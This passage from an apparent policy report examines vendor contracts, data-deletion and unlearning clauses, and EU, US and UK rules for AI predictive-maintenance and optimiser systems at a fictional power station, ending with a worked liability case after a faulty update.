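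The operator will naturally ask the vendor to accept full liability, but this would be expensive. The vendor's 300 customers have about 30 failures a year. If the model misses a fifth of them, the vendor would owe $8 million for each of the six, or $48 million a year. That is $160,000 per customer, and the vendor would have to raise the subscription by 80% to cover it. The station would in effect be buying insurance from a software company, and an insurer could probably sell it the same cover for less.

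A more sensible contract bases the vendor's liability on the cause of the loss. No model catches every failure, so the vendor should lose only part of its fee for ordinary missed warnings, and only if its detection rate falls below the promised level. The contract should measure that rate across the whole fleet, because one station may have a single failure in ten years. A higher liability cap, perhaps ten times the annual fee, should apply if the vendor leaks the station's data, trains on them without permission or changes the optimiser without approval, because it can control these actions. There should be no cap for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

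Even a high cap is worth only what the vendor can pay. If one bad update affected all 300 customers and the vendor had $50 million of insurance, each would get about $167,000. The station should ask for the insurance certificate and check whether the limit applies to each claim or to all claims together. (A contract also can't settle everything about liability, since product-safety and liability law may apply whatever the parties sign.)

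### Exit

The station should be able to change vendors without losing its history. It needs a copy of its readings, the model's past predictions and the record of which ones proved right, in a format another supplier can use. The vendor may object that the predictions come from its proprietary model and would help a competitor. A fair compromise lets the station keep the predictions, use them for its own plant and share them with a new supplier for testing, but not for training a rival model.

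EU law gives customers of cloud services rights when they switch providers. The contract must let them switch with at most two months' notice and normally a 30-day transition, followed by at least 30 days to retrieve their data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch. It is uncertain whether a subscription to predictions counts as a cloud service under these rules, and some of them don't apply to services built mainly for one customer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Commission's proposal would also exempt smaller providers from switching duties under contracts signed before 12 September 2025. The station should write the same periods into its contract so that they apply even if the law doesn't cover the service.

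### Deleting data from a trained model

A clause that requires the vendor to delete the station's data normally covers files but not the model trained on them. For example, a very simple model might store the normal vibration level for a type of generator, calculated by averaging ten machines. If the station's machine runs at 6.0 mm/s and the other nine average 4.0, the model stores (9 × 4.0 + 6.0)/10 = 4.2. After the vendor deletes the station's readings, the model still stores 4.2 instead of the 4.0 it would have stored without them.

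The sure way to remove this influence is to retrain the model without the station's records. The training may take only a night, but the new version needs the same tests as any other, which can take weeks. If a tenth of the vendor's 300 customers leave each year, retraining separately for each of those 30 would be a heavy burden. A vendor that already retrains every month can leave former customers' records out of the next version with little extra work.

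Deleting a station's readings from the dataset removes their influence from the next version of the model only if the vendor trains that version from scratch. Many developers instead continue training from the previous version because it is faster, and the station's influence then passes from each version to the next. To remove it, the vendor has to go back to a version from before the station joined and repeat all later training without the station's readings. The operator should ask which method the vendor uses before agreeing to a deletion clause.

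Vendors can make a customer's data easier to delete by dividing customers into, say, ten groups, training a smaller model on each group's data and combining the models' predictions. When a customer leaves, the vendor retrains only one of the ten models. But the product would be worse at finding rare faults, because each model learns from only 30 generators and about three failures a year. If a tenth of failures come from loose windings, each model gets one example roughly every three years, which may be too few to learn the pattern.

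Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular records from a model without fully retraining it. Some adjust the model's parameters to approximate what they would have been without those records, which takes less computation than full retraining but is harder to verify. An auditor could run a membership inference attack to test whether the model's outputs still reveal that the station's readings were in its training data. If they do, the unlearning has failed, but a negative result doesn't prove that it worked.

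Deletion can even expose the data. Anyone who has both versions of the simple model can calculate 10 × 4.2 − 9 × 4.0 = 6.0, the station's exact reading. A reading would be harder to recover from a large neural network, but comparing the two versions could still reveal something about the deleted data. The vendor should therefore delete or lock away old versions too. If it has installed copies at other customers' plants, it may not be able to recall them all, and those customers may need the old version as a fallback.

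The vendor's best objection is about safety, because if the station supplied one of only three known examples of a fault, removing that example could leave other plants with a worse warning system. The station also agreed to share the example when it joined. The contract could reasonably let the vendor keep models trained on approved failure records and require retraining only if the vendor used other data without permission.

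Preventing unwanted training is much easier than reversing it, so the operator should put most of its effort into the clause on permitted uses. The vendor can support that clause with the ledger of training data described earlier, which lists the model versions that used the station's records. Without such a ledger, the operator has little way to verify a certificate of deletion.

### A weak and a strong data clause

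A vendor's standard terms for the generator model might include this clause:

> The Vendor may use Customer Data to provide and improve its products and services and for other legitimate business purposes, as described in its data policy as updated from time to time. After termination, the Vendor will delete Customer Data within a commercially reasonable period.

"Improve its products" permits training on everything the station sends, for any product and with no end date. The clause doesn't define "Customer Data", so the vendor could argue that averages and predictions are its own. The reference to a policy lets the vendor change the terms without the station's agreement. In the EU, this part would be open to challenge, since the Data Act's preamble calls for clear purposes and the user's informed agreement to any change. The deletion promise has no date and doesn't mention backups, the cloud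 host or trained models.

The station could propose this instead:

> 1. "Station Data" means the readings in Schedule A, anything calculated from them that relates to the Station, and all predictions about the Station's generator.
> 2. The Vendor may use Station Data only to predict failures of the Station's generator and to check those predictions.
> 3. The Vendor may train models for other customers only on failure records that the Station has approved in writing. Each record covers at most 90 days before a failure and 90 days of normal running.
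> 4. The Vendor shall keep Station Data encrypted, in the countries named in Schedule B, and separately from its control-system files. It may share Station Data only with the cloud host named in Schedule B, and is responsible for that host's conduct.
> 5. Within 30 days after this contract ends, the Vendor shall return a copy of Station Data and delete its own copies. It shall delete backups within 90 days. It may keep approved failure records and models trained on them.
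> 6. If the Vendor trains a model on Station Data other than approved failure records, it shall stop using that model within 60 days, replace it with one trained without those data, and list the affected versions in a signed statement.
> 7. Only a document signed by both parties may change this clause.

The vendor will resist paragraph 6 most, because one mistake could force it to replace a model that 300 customers use. The station could allow 120 days if the vendor itself discovers and reports the mistake. An independent annual check of the vendor's ledger would increase the chance of discovering a breach.

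The stronger clause can't stop a thief, and the station may never learn about a breach that the vendor hides. It also gives the station's engineers more work, because they have to review each failure record before approving it. The stronger clause is still preferable to the weak one, but these problems are reasons to keep the list in Schedule A short.

### Small utilities

A waterworks that pays $15,000 a year for a pumping model won't persuade a large vendor to rewrite its terms. It has the most influence before it chooses a vendor, when it can send the same short list of questions to three bidders and tell them it will choose based on their answers. It should also ask to make the answers part of the contract. Vendors often promise more in sales documents than in their standard terms, and attaching the answers requires no new legal drafting.

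Several utilities can buy together. Forty waterworks paying $15,000 each a year can offer a vendor a $600,000 annual contract, and they can share one lawyer and one technical reviewer. Joint buying takes time to organise, and the members have to agree on their requirements, but water companies with similar pumps probably need similar clauses.

A small utility in the EU should object to bad data terms in writing, even if it expects a refusal. The protection against imposed terms depends on an attempt to negotiate, so a customer that accepts them without objecting may lose it. An email asking to change the training clause, together with the vendor's reply, could be enough to prove the attempt. A publicly owned utility should first check that it counts as an enterprise under the Act.

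Disputes over access needn't be expensive either. If a vendor withholds data on grounds of trade secrets or security, the utility can complain to the national authority. If the vendor agrees, the utility can also take the dispute to a certified dispute settlement body, which has to decide within 90 days. The vendor pays all the body's fees if the utility wins, and a utility that loses doesn't have to reimburse the vendor's costs unless it clearly acted in bad faith. The decision is binding only if both sides accepted that beforehand.

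If the vendor won't change the contract, the utility can still protect itself by technical means. It can withhold data from the vendor and block the model from writing to the controls, so it doesn't need a promise about that data or an approval clause for the model. It can also sign for one year instead of five and keep the old pumping schedule ready. If the utility can negotiate only three points, they should probably be an off switch that it controls, no training on its data without consent, and a copy of its data when it leaves.

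## What the law requires of vendors and operators

Some legal duties apply regardless of the contract. The European Union imposes the most. If the fictional station were there, five EU laws would affect it, as would the Data Act, which governs access to readings. These laws bind different companies, and lawmakers have moved several of the dates, so the table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

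| EU law | Who has the main duties | Already in effect | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | Everything else, from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | Medium and large operators in listed sectors | National laws, due since October 2024 | Possibly simpler reporting |
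| AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | Bans on certain practices; support for staff's understanding of AI | High-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery and safety components | Only the older Machinery Directive | The regulation itself, from 20 January 2027; extra AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
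| Product Liability Directive | Makers and importers | Only the older directive of 1985 | New rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

This act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers remote processing by the maker if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The PLC and the optimiser are clearly covered. The generator model probably isn't, because it is a cloud service and the control system works without it. That could change if the vendor supplied a program that ran at the station and needed the cloud model to be of any use.

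From December 2027, makers will have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and document how they did so. They must compile a bill of materials but need not give it to customers, so operators still need a contract clause to get it.

The maker must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long customers can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The act's preamble lists industrial control systems among products that often stay in use much longer, so a vendor that sells a PLC expected to last 15 years will find a five-year support period hard to justify.

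Two parts of the act help a plant that can't install updates quickly. Where technically feasible, makers must supply security fixes separately from new functions, so the station could patch the optimiser's server without accepting a retrained model. Although the act generally favours automatic updates, its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where such updates could disrupt operations.

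The full duties won't apply to products already on the market in December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty covers older products too. When a maker learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users, which gives the station a legal right to some of the notices it would otherwise have to negotiate for.

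These requirements concern security. If the optimiser picks damaging setpoints because its supplier trained it badly, and no attacker is involved, the supplier probably does not have to report it under this act.

### NIS2 and the operator's suppliers

NIS2 puts duties on the operator, but because it is a directive, national laws set the exact obligations. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) explains that EU countries had to apply those laws from 18 October 2024 and that several missed the date. NIS2 normally covers electricity producers with at least 50 staff. It leaves out most small waterworks, although a country can choose to include them.

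A covered operator must manage the risks in its supply chain. It must consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier, the quality of the supplier's products and how securely the supplier develops them. The operator's directors must approve the measures it takes, and national law can make the directors liable for failures.

At the station, the direct suppliers are the OT vendor, the AI supplier and the integrator. The cloud host is a supplier's supplier, so the operator's duty covers it only indirectly, although cloud companies have their own duties under NIS2. Galvão and colleagues cite criticism that NIS2 strengthens accountability in supply chains but may overlook their technical complexity.

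### High-risk AI in critical infrastructure

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a plant can fall into this class if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside assessment before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, delayed these rules and redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. Under the next paragraph, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

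Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system for logging and human oversight. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard to help with compliance with the AI Act, on quality management, appeared in the EU's Official Journal only in October.

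The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission published them in May, before lawmakers settled the new definition. Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, expects the final version by the end of the year.

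According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft applies the infrastructure category only if the operator is a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive. The same optimiser could therefore be high-risk at one power station and not at another. An operator doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation, and can ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents instead.

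### Classifying the station's two systems

Suppose the government has designated the station's operator. The steps then run as follows.

| Question | Generator model | Temperature optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it help run the supply of electricity? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is the operator a critical entity? | Yes; otherwise skip to question 5 | Yes; otherwise skip to question 5 |
| 3. Is its purpose to prevent or reduce danger? | Probably not: it helps plan maintenance | No: it saves fuel |
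| 4. Would its failure endanger people? | Not while alarms, inspections and the safety system remain | Disputable |
| 5. Is it a safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Result | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |

Question 3 is a closer call for the generator model than it looks. McCann FitzGerald lists six safety functions in the draft guidelines, including the detection of maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. A failing generator bearing might fit that description. But the station's position is much the same as that of an example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines that is out of scope because it doesn't control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently.

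That result depends on the operator keeping its alarm limits and inspections. If it removed them and relied on the model as the generator's main protection, it would be changing the model's purpose and could become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The omnibus requires the original provider to help in such a case by supplying documentation, information on known failure modes and targeted technical access. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so vendors have a strong incentive to say this in their manuals.

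The optimiser is harder to classify because of question 4. Its purpose is to optimise performance, which suggests exclusion, but overheated steam can burst a pipe. The regulation doesn't specify whether to take the plant's other protections into account when judging a failure. A bad setpoint should trip the turbine without injuring anyone if the safety system is working, but could kill somebody if it isn't.

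The Commission excludes AI that optimises a grid by forecasting demand, because separate systems handle the core safety functions, but includes AI that adjusts traffic lights. The optimiser is more like the traffic-light AI in one respect, since it acts on the process instead of advising a person. It still seems closer to the grid example overall, because the station has an independent system that cuts the fuel, while traffic lights have no such system to stop the cars.

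Slow tube wear probably doesn't make an optimiser high-risk. The general definition includes danger to property, but the paragraph that brings optimisation tools back into the high-risk class covers only health and safety. On a literal reading, an optimiser that could ruin a boiler without endangering anyone would stay outside that class.

Question 5 matters because the boiler is pressure equipment. The optimiser came from a separate company, years after the boiler entered service, and nobody sold it as a safety component. A boiler maker that built similar AI into a new boiler's protective equipment would probably get a different answer.

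The supplier should put its classification in writing, along with the protections the classification assumes. If the station later connects the optimiser and the safety system to the same temperature sensor, the reasoning behind the classification may no longer hold.

Even a high-risk version might be exempt for years. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one earlier sale exempts later copies of the same model. Retraining on newer records probably leaves the design unchanged, while giving the optimiser control of a second setpoint probably changes it. The regulation doesn't settle either case. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect a municipal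 waterworks.

The providers and the operator of the station's two systems must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever class the systems fall into. The omnibus clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Safety functions that change themselves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the old machinery rules on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, so their makers can't certify them alone. The same applies to machinery with such a system built in, but the body assesses only that system.

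For example, a press might have a camera that learns to recognise hands and stops the machine when it detects one. The maker must ensure that learning can't take the press beyond its defined task and range of movement, that the safety system records data about its decisions, and that the machine can be corrected at any time.

Neither of the station's systems performs a safety function, so these rules don't apply to them. They would apply if a supplier replaced the turbine's conventional overspeed protection with a machine-learning model. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that was trained once in the supplier's office and never changes at the plant. A supplier can avoid this question by keeping machine learning out of the safety function.

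The omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system. The Commission will write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to design products to allow for requirements that the Commission has not yet written.

### Liability for defective products

The new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe.

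The operator can recover almost nothing under the directive for damage to its own plant. Only natural persons can claim, and the station's owner is a company. Even an individual who owned the station couldn't claim for the boiler, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Lost electricity sales aren't covered either.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive can protect people who work at industrial sites. If an AI optimiser helped cause a burst that scalded a technician, she could claim against the AI supplier, and no cap in the supplier's contract with the site's operator would limit her claim. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but a substantial modification, even through a software update, can bring an older product under it.

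The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. When a company's equipment fails, liability still depends almost entirely on the contract and national law.

### The United States

The US has no general law on AI in operational technology. The closest thing to a binding rule on vendors is CIP-013, a supply-chain standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the power grid. It binds grid companies but does not directly bind their vendors.

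A company under CIP-013 needs a plan for managing risk when it buys equipment and software for its more important control systems. The plan has to cover:

- notice from the vendor of incidents involving its products
- coordination of the response to those incidents
- notice when a vendor employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software and patches are genuine and unaltered
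- controls on remote access that the vendor initiates

These are sensible subjects for a contract, but the requirement to carry out the plan expressly excludes the contract's actual terms and whether the vendor keeps to them. An operator that asked for every item and got none could therefore still comply. The standard also doesn't require companies to renegotiate existing contracts.

The station might not have to ask, because CIP-013 covers only systems that NERC rates as medium or high impact. A power station usually reaches the medium level at 1,500 megawatts, so this one, with a single generator of about 400 megawatts, would probably be low impact. It would then have lighter duties. Since April 2026, these have included being able to identify and disable vendors' remote access and to detect malicious traffic through it.

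NERC's rules on protected information use the same threshold. They cover information that could help someone gain unauthorised access to a grid control system or threaten its security. A network diagram with addresses would usually qualify, but a month of vibration readings usually wouldn't. If a vendor's employee can both obtain and use protected information, the operator must authorise that access, check at least every 15 months that it is still needed, and revoke it promptly when the person leaves. A cloud host that holds only encrypted files, without the key, can obtain the information but not use it, which gives operators another reason to keep their backup keys themselves.

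Elsewhere the main texts are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the joint guidance led by CISA doesn't settle how to allocate liability, and that fault may be hard to establish if nobody can reconstruct the AI's decision.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in a negligence case, where a judge or jury asks what a reasonably careful company would have done and either side can offer the guidance as evidence. An operator that gave an AI system write-back with no way to switch it off would have trouble explaining why it ignored CISA's advice. Following the guidance isn't a complete defence, and neither is following industry practice. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

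Guidance becomes binding between two companies when they write it into their contract. A clause such as "The supplier shall follow CISA's guidance" does this poorly, because much of that guidance is advice to operators. Copying the specific duty into the contract is better, such as prompt notice when the model gives improper advice.

### The United Kingdom

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the UK's network security rules to more suppliers by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers" to companies the rules already cover. Under the bill as introduced, regulators would consider whether an incident at the supplier could disrupt an essential service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or society. A company whose optimiser runs 50 British power stations is more likely to be designated than one with a single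 customer.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November and that the Lords will return to the bill on 7 December. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* adds that many of the reforms need secondary legislation before they take effect. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *UK Cyber Security Resilience Bill Lords committee September 2026* projects that this will take until about 2028.

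Regulated companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would extend to incidents that affected a system's security but had not yet disrupted the service. Business Quarter adds that managed service providers, relevant digital service providers and data centre operators would also have to identify and notify customers likely to be affected. An AI supplier that manages the optimiser's server remotely might count as a managed service provider. A warning from the cloud host might still reach the station only through the OT vendor.

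The government is also trying to cover AI more directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur. Consultation and further legislation are to follow. The amendment, as described, does not settle what suppliers must do to prevent such incidents.

### One faulty update, from burst to bill

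Suppose the AI supplier releases a new version of the optimiser in January 2027. The station's engineers test and approve it, but their tests cover low load only briefly. At low load, the new version combines cold feed water with hot steam, and the engineers have not yet added a rule against that combination. A boiler tube overheats and bursts at 03:00 on Tuesday 12 January. The safety system shuts the boiler down and nobody is hurt. Repairs cost $3 million and the lost output another $5 million.

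An EU operator should assume that NIS2 applies. The directive's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, and a loss on this scale is probably significant. Reporting is safer because nobody can know on the first morning whether an intruder altered the update, although a lawyer could argue that a badly chosen temperature didn't compromise any data or service in the directive's sense. The first warning is due by 03:00 on Wednesday, the fuller notice by 03:00 on Friday and the final report a month after that notice.

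The AI supplier probably has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to report a fault caused by an ordinary training error. But if it discovers that somebody tampered with the update in its build system, it must report this within 24 hours of the discovery. It must also inform its customers.

| Place | Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Operator, under NIS2 | National response team or authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month later |
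| EU | AI supplier, if an attacker caused the fault | National response team and ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month later |
| EU | AI supplier, if the optimiser is high-risk and those rules apply to it | Market surveillance authority | Normally 15 days at most; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| UK | Operator, if large enough for the present regulations to cover it | Energy authority | 72 hours now; 24 and 72 hours under the bill |
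| US | Probably nobody, for an accidental fault at a station of this size | None | None |

In the US, NERC's cyber incident rules cover malicious or suspicious events, and its thresholds for reporting lost generation are far above 400 megawatts. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours, but CISA's rule determines which companies and incidents the law covers. If someone were injured, workplace safety law would apply everywhere.

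Making these reports does not compensate the operator for the boiler. Suppose the optimiser costs $300,000 a year and the contract caps the supplier's liability for ordinary errors at one year's fee. The operator would recover at most $300,000, less than 4% of its loss. If the supplier had installed the update without approval, and the contract set a cap of ten times the fee for that breach, the operator could recover up to $3 million. The operator or its insurer would bear the rest. The operator should check its policy now, because many property policies exclude or limit losses from software failures.

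The supplier would also point out that the station's engineers approved the update and hadn't ruled out the dangerous combination. That could reduce the award further, depending on national law. The operator's best evidence would be its own log, the test report and any written promise about the loads at which the model is valid.

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that ship operators could not sue in tort over turbines that had damaged only themselves, and had to rely on their contracts. Many state courts apply a similar rule. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed recovery for equipment that a ship's first user had added, because it counted as other property. Both were maritime cases, but a station's operator could use them to argue that the boiler and the optimiser are separate products,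 so the loss isn't just a product damaging itself. The operator would still have to prove fault or a defect, and the contract's liability cap could still apply.

### Paperwork against incentives

Many companies object that these laws overlap and take skilled people away from security work, and the objection has some merit. After an attack through the optimiser, the operator and the supplier could each have to file three reports about the same event, while the engineers who understand it best also have to restart the plant. Galvão and colleagues, who worked inside a large manufacturer, describe the number of overlapping cybersecurity frameworks as one of the main challenges, and found NIS2 itself hard to translate into technical measures. The European Union partly accepted the objection when it delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, citing a heavier burden than expected while standards and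 authorities weren't ready.

In ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, the British security company NCC Group also questions whether the UK bill's requirements will lead to measurable improvement. NCC Group sells security services, but it has no obvious commercial reason to play down new regulation.

The claim that regulation slows patches is weaker, at least for the Cyber Resilience Act. According to its preamble, a security update that doesn't change a product's purpose normally isn't a substantial modification, so the maker doesn't need to start a new assessment. At the station, most of the delay comes from testing and waiting for an outage, and both would happen without any law.

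Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that predates the rules stays exempt only until its design changes significantly. A supplier could therefore postpone a safety improvement to an older system because the change would subject the system to all the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Regulators could reduce this problem by making clear that adding a safeguard to an existing system doesn't count as a significant change.

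Those who favour binding rules reply that vendors had little reason to act on voluntary guidance, and a hypothetical calculation supports this. Suppose 500 plants use the same optimiser, and a security flaw gives each plant a 1% chance per year of losing $8 million. On average, five plants a year would lose a total of $40 million. If liability is capped at $300,000 per affected plant, the vendor would pay $1.5 million. If preventing the flaw costs $2 million a year, the vendor saves $500,000 a year by not preventing it. The risk of a bad reputation might change the calculation, but only if customers can tell which vendors are careless before they buy.

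A legal duty changes vendors' behaviour more reliably than negotiation with customers does. Breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because manufacturers must supply secure default settings to everyone, a small waterworks that couldn't negotiate for them will get them too.

An attack on French supermarkets in October shows what such duties might prevent and what they can't. HSF Kramer reports that intruders made refrigerators in hundreds of shops heat up and spoil the food. France's cybersecurity agency first suspected a flaw in a vendor's software, but its director later said the main cause was systems exposed to the internet with no firewall and only weak passwords. A duty to ship secure default settings might have prevented some of this, but it can't stop an installer from connecting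 a controller to the internet. Preventing that requires duties on operators and integrators, which NIS2 imposes only on companies within its scope.

The case for binding security rules on vendors therefore seems stronger than the case against them. The objection to duplicate reports is fair, but it has a fairly simple remedy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, so that a company could file once. Lawmakers haven't adopted the proposal yet.

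The arithmetic is the same whether an attack or bad training causes the loss, but the law treats the two causes differently. If the optimiser is outside the high-risk class, the EU will soon require its supplier to make it secure, but no comparably detailed rule will require the supplier to show that its setpoints are safe for a particular boiler. Lawmakers could narrow that gap by classifying any AI with write-back to hazardous equipment as high-risk, even if a separate safety system is in place. That would also cover many harmless energy-saving tools, whose suppliers could reasonably object to the extra paperwork.
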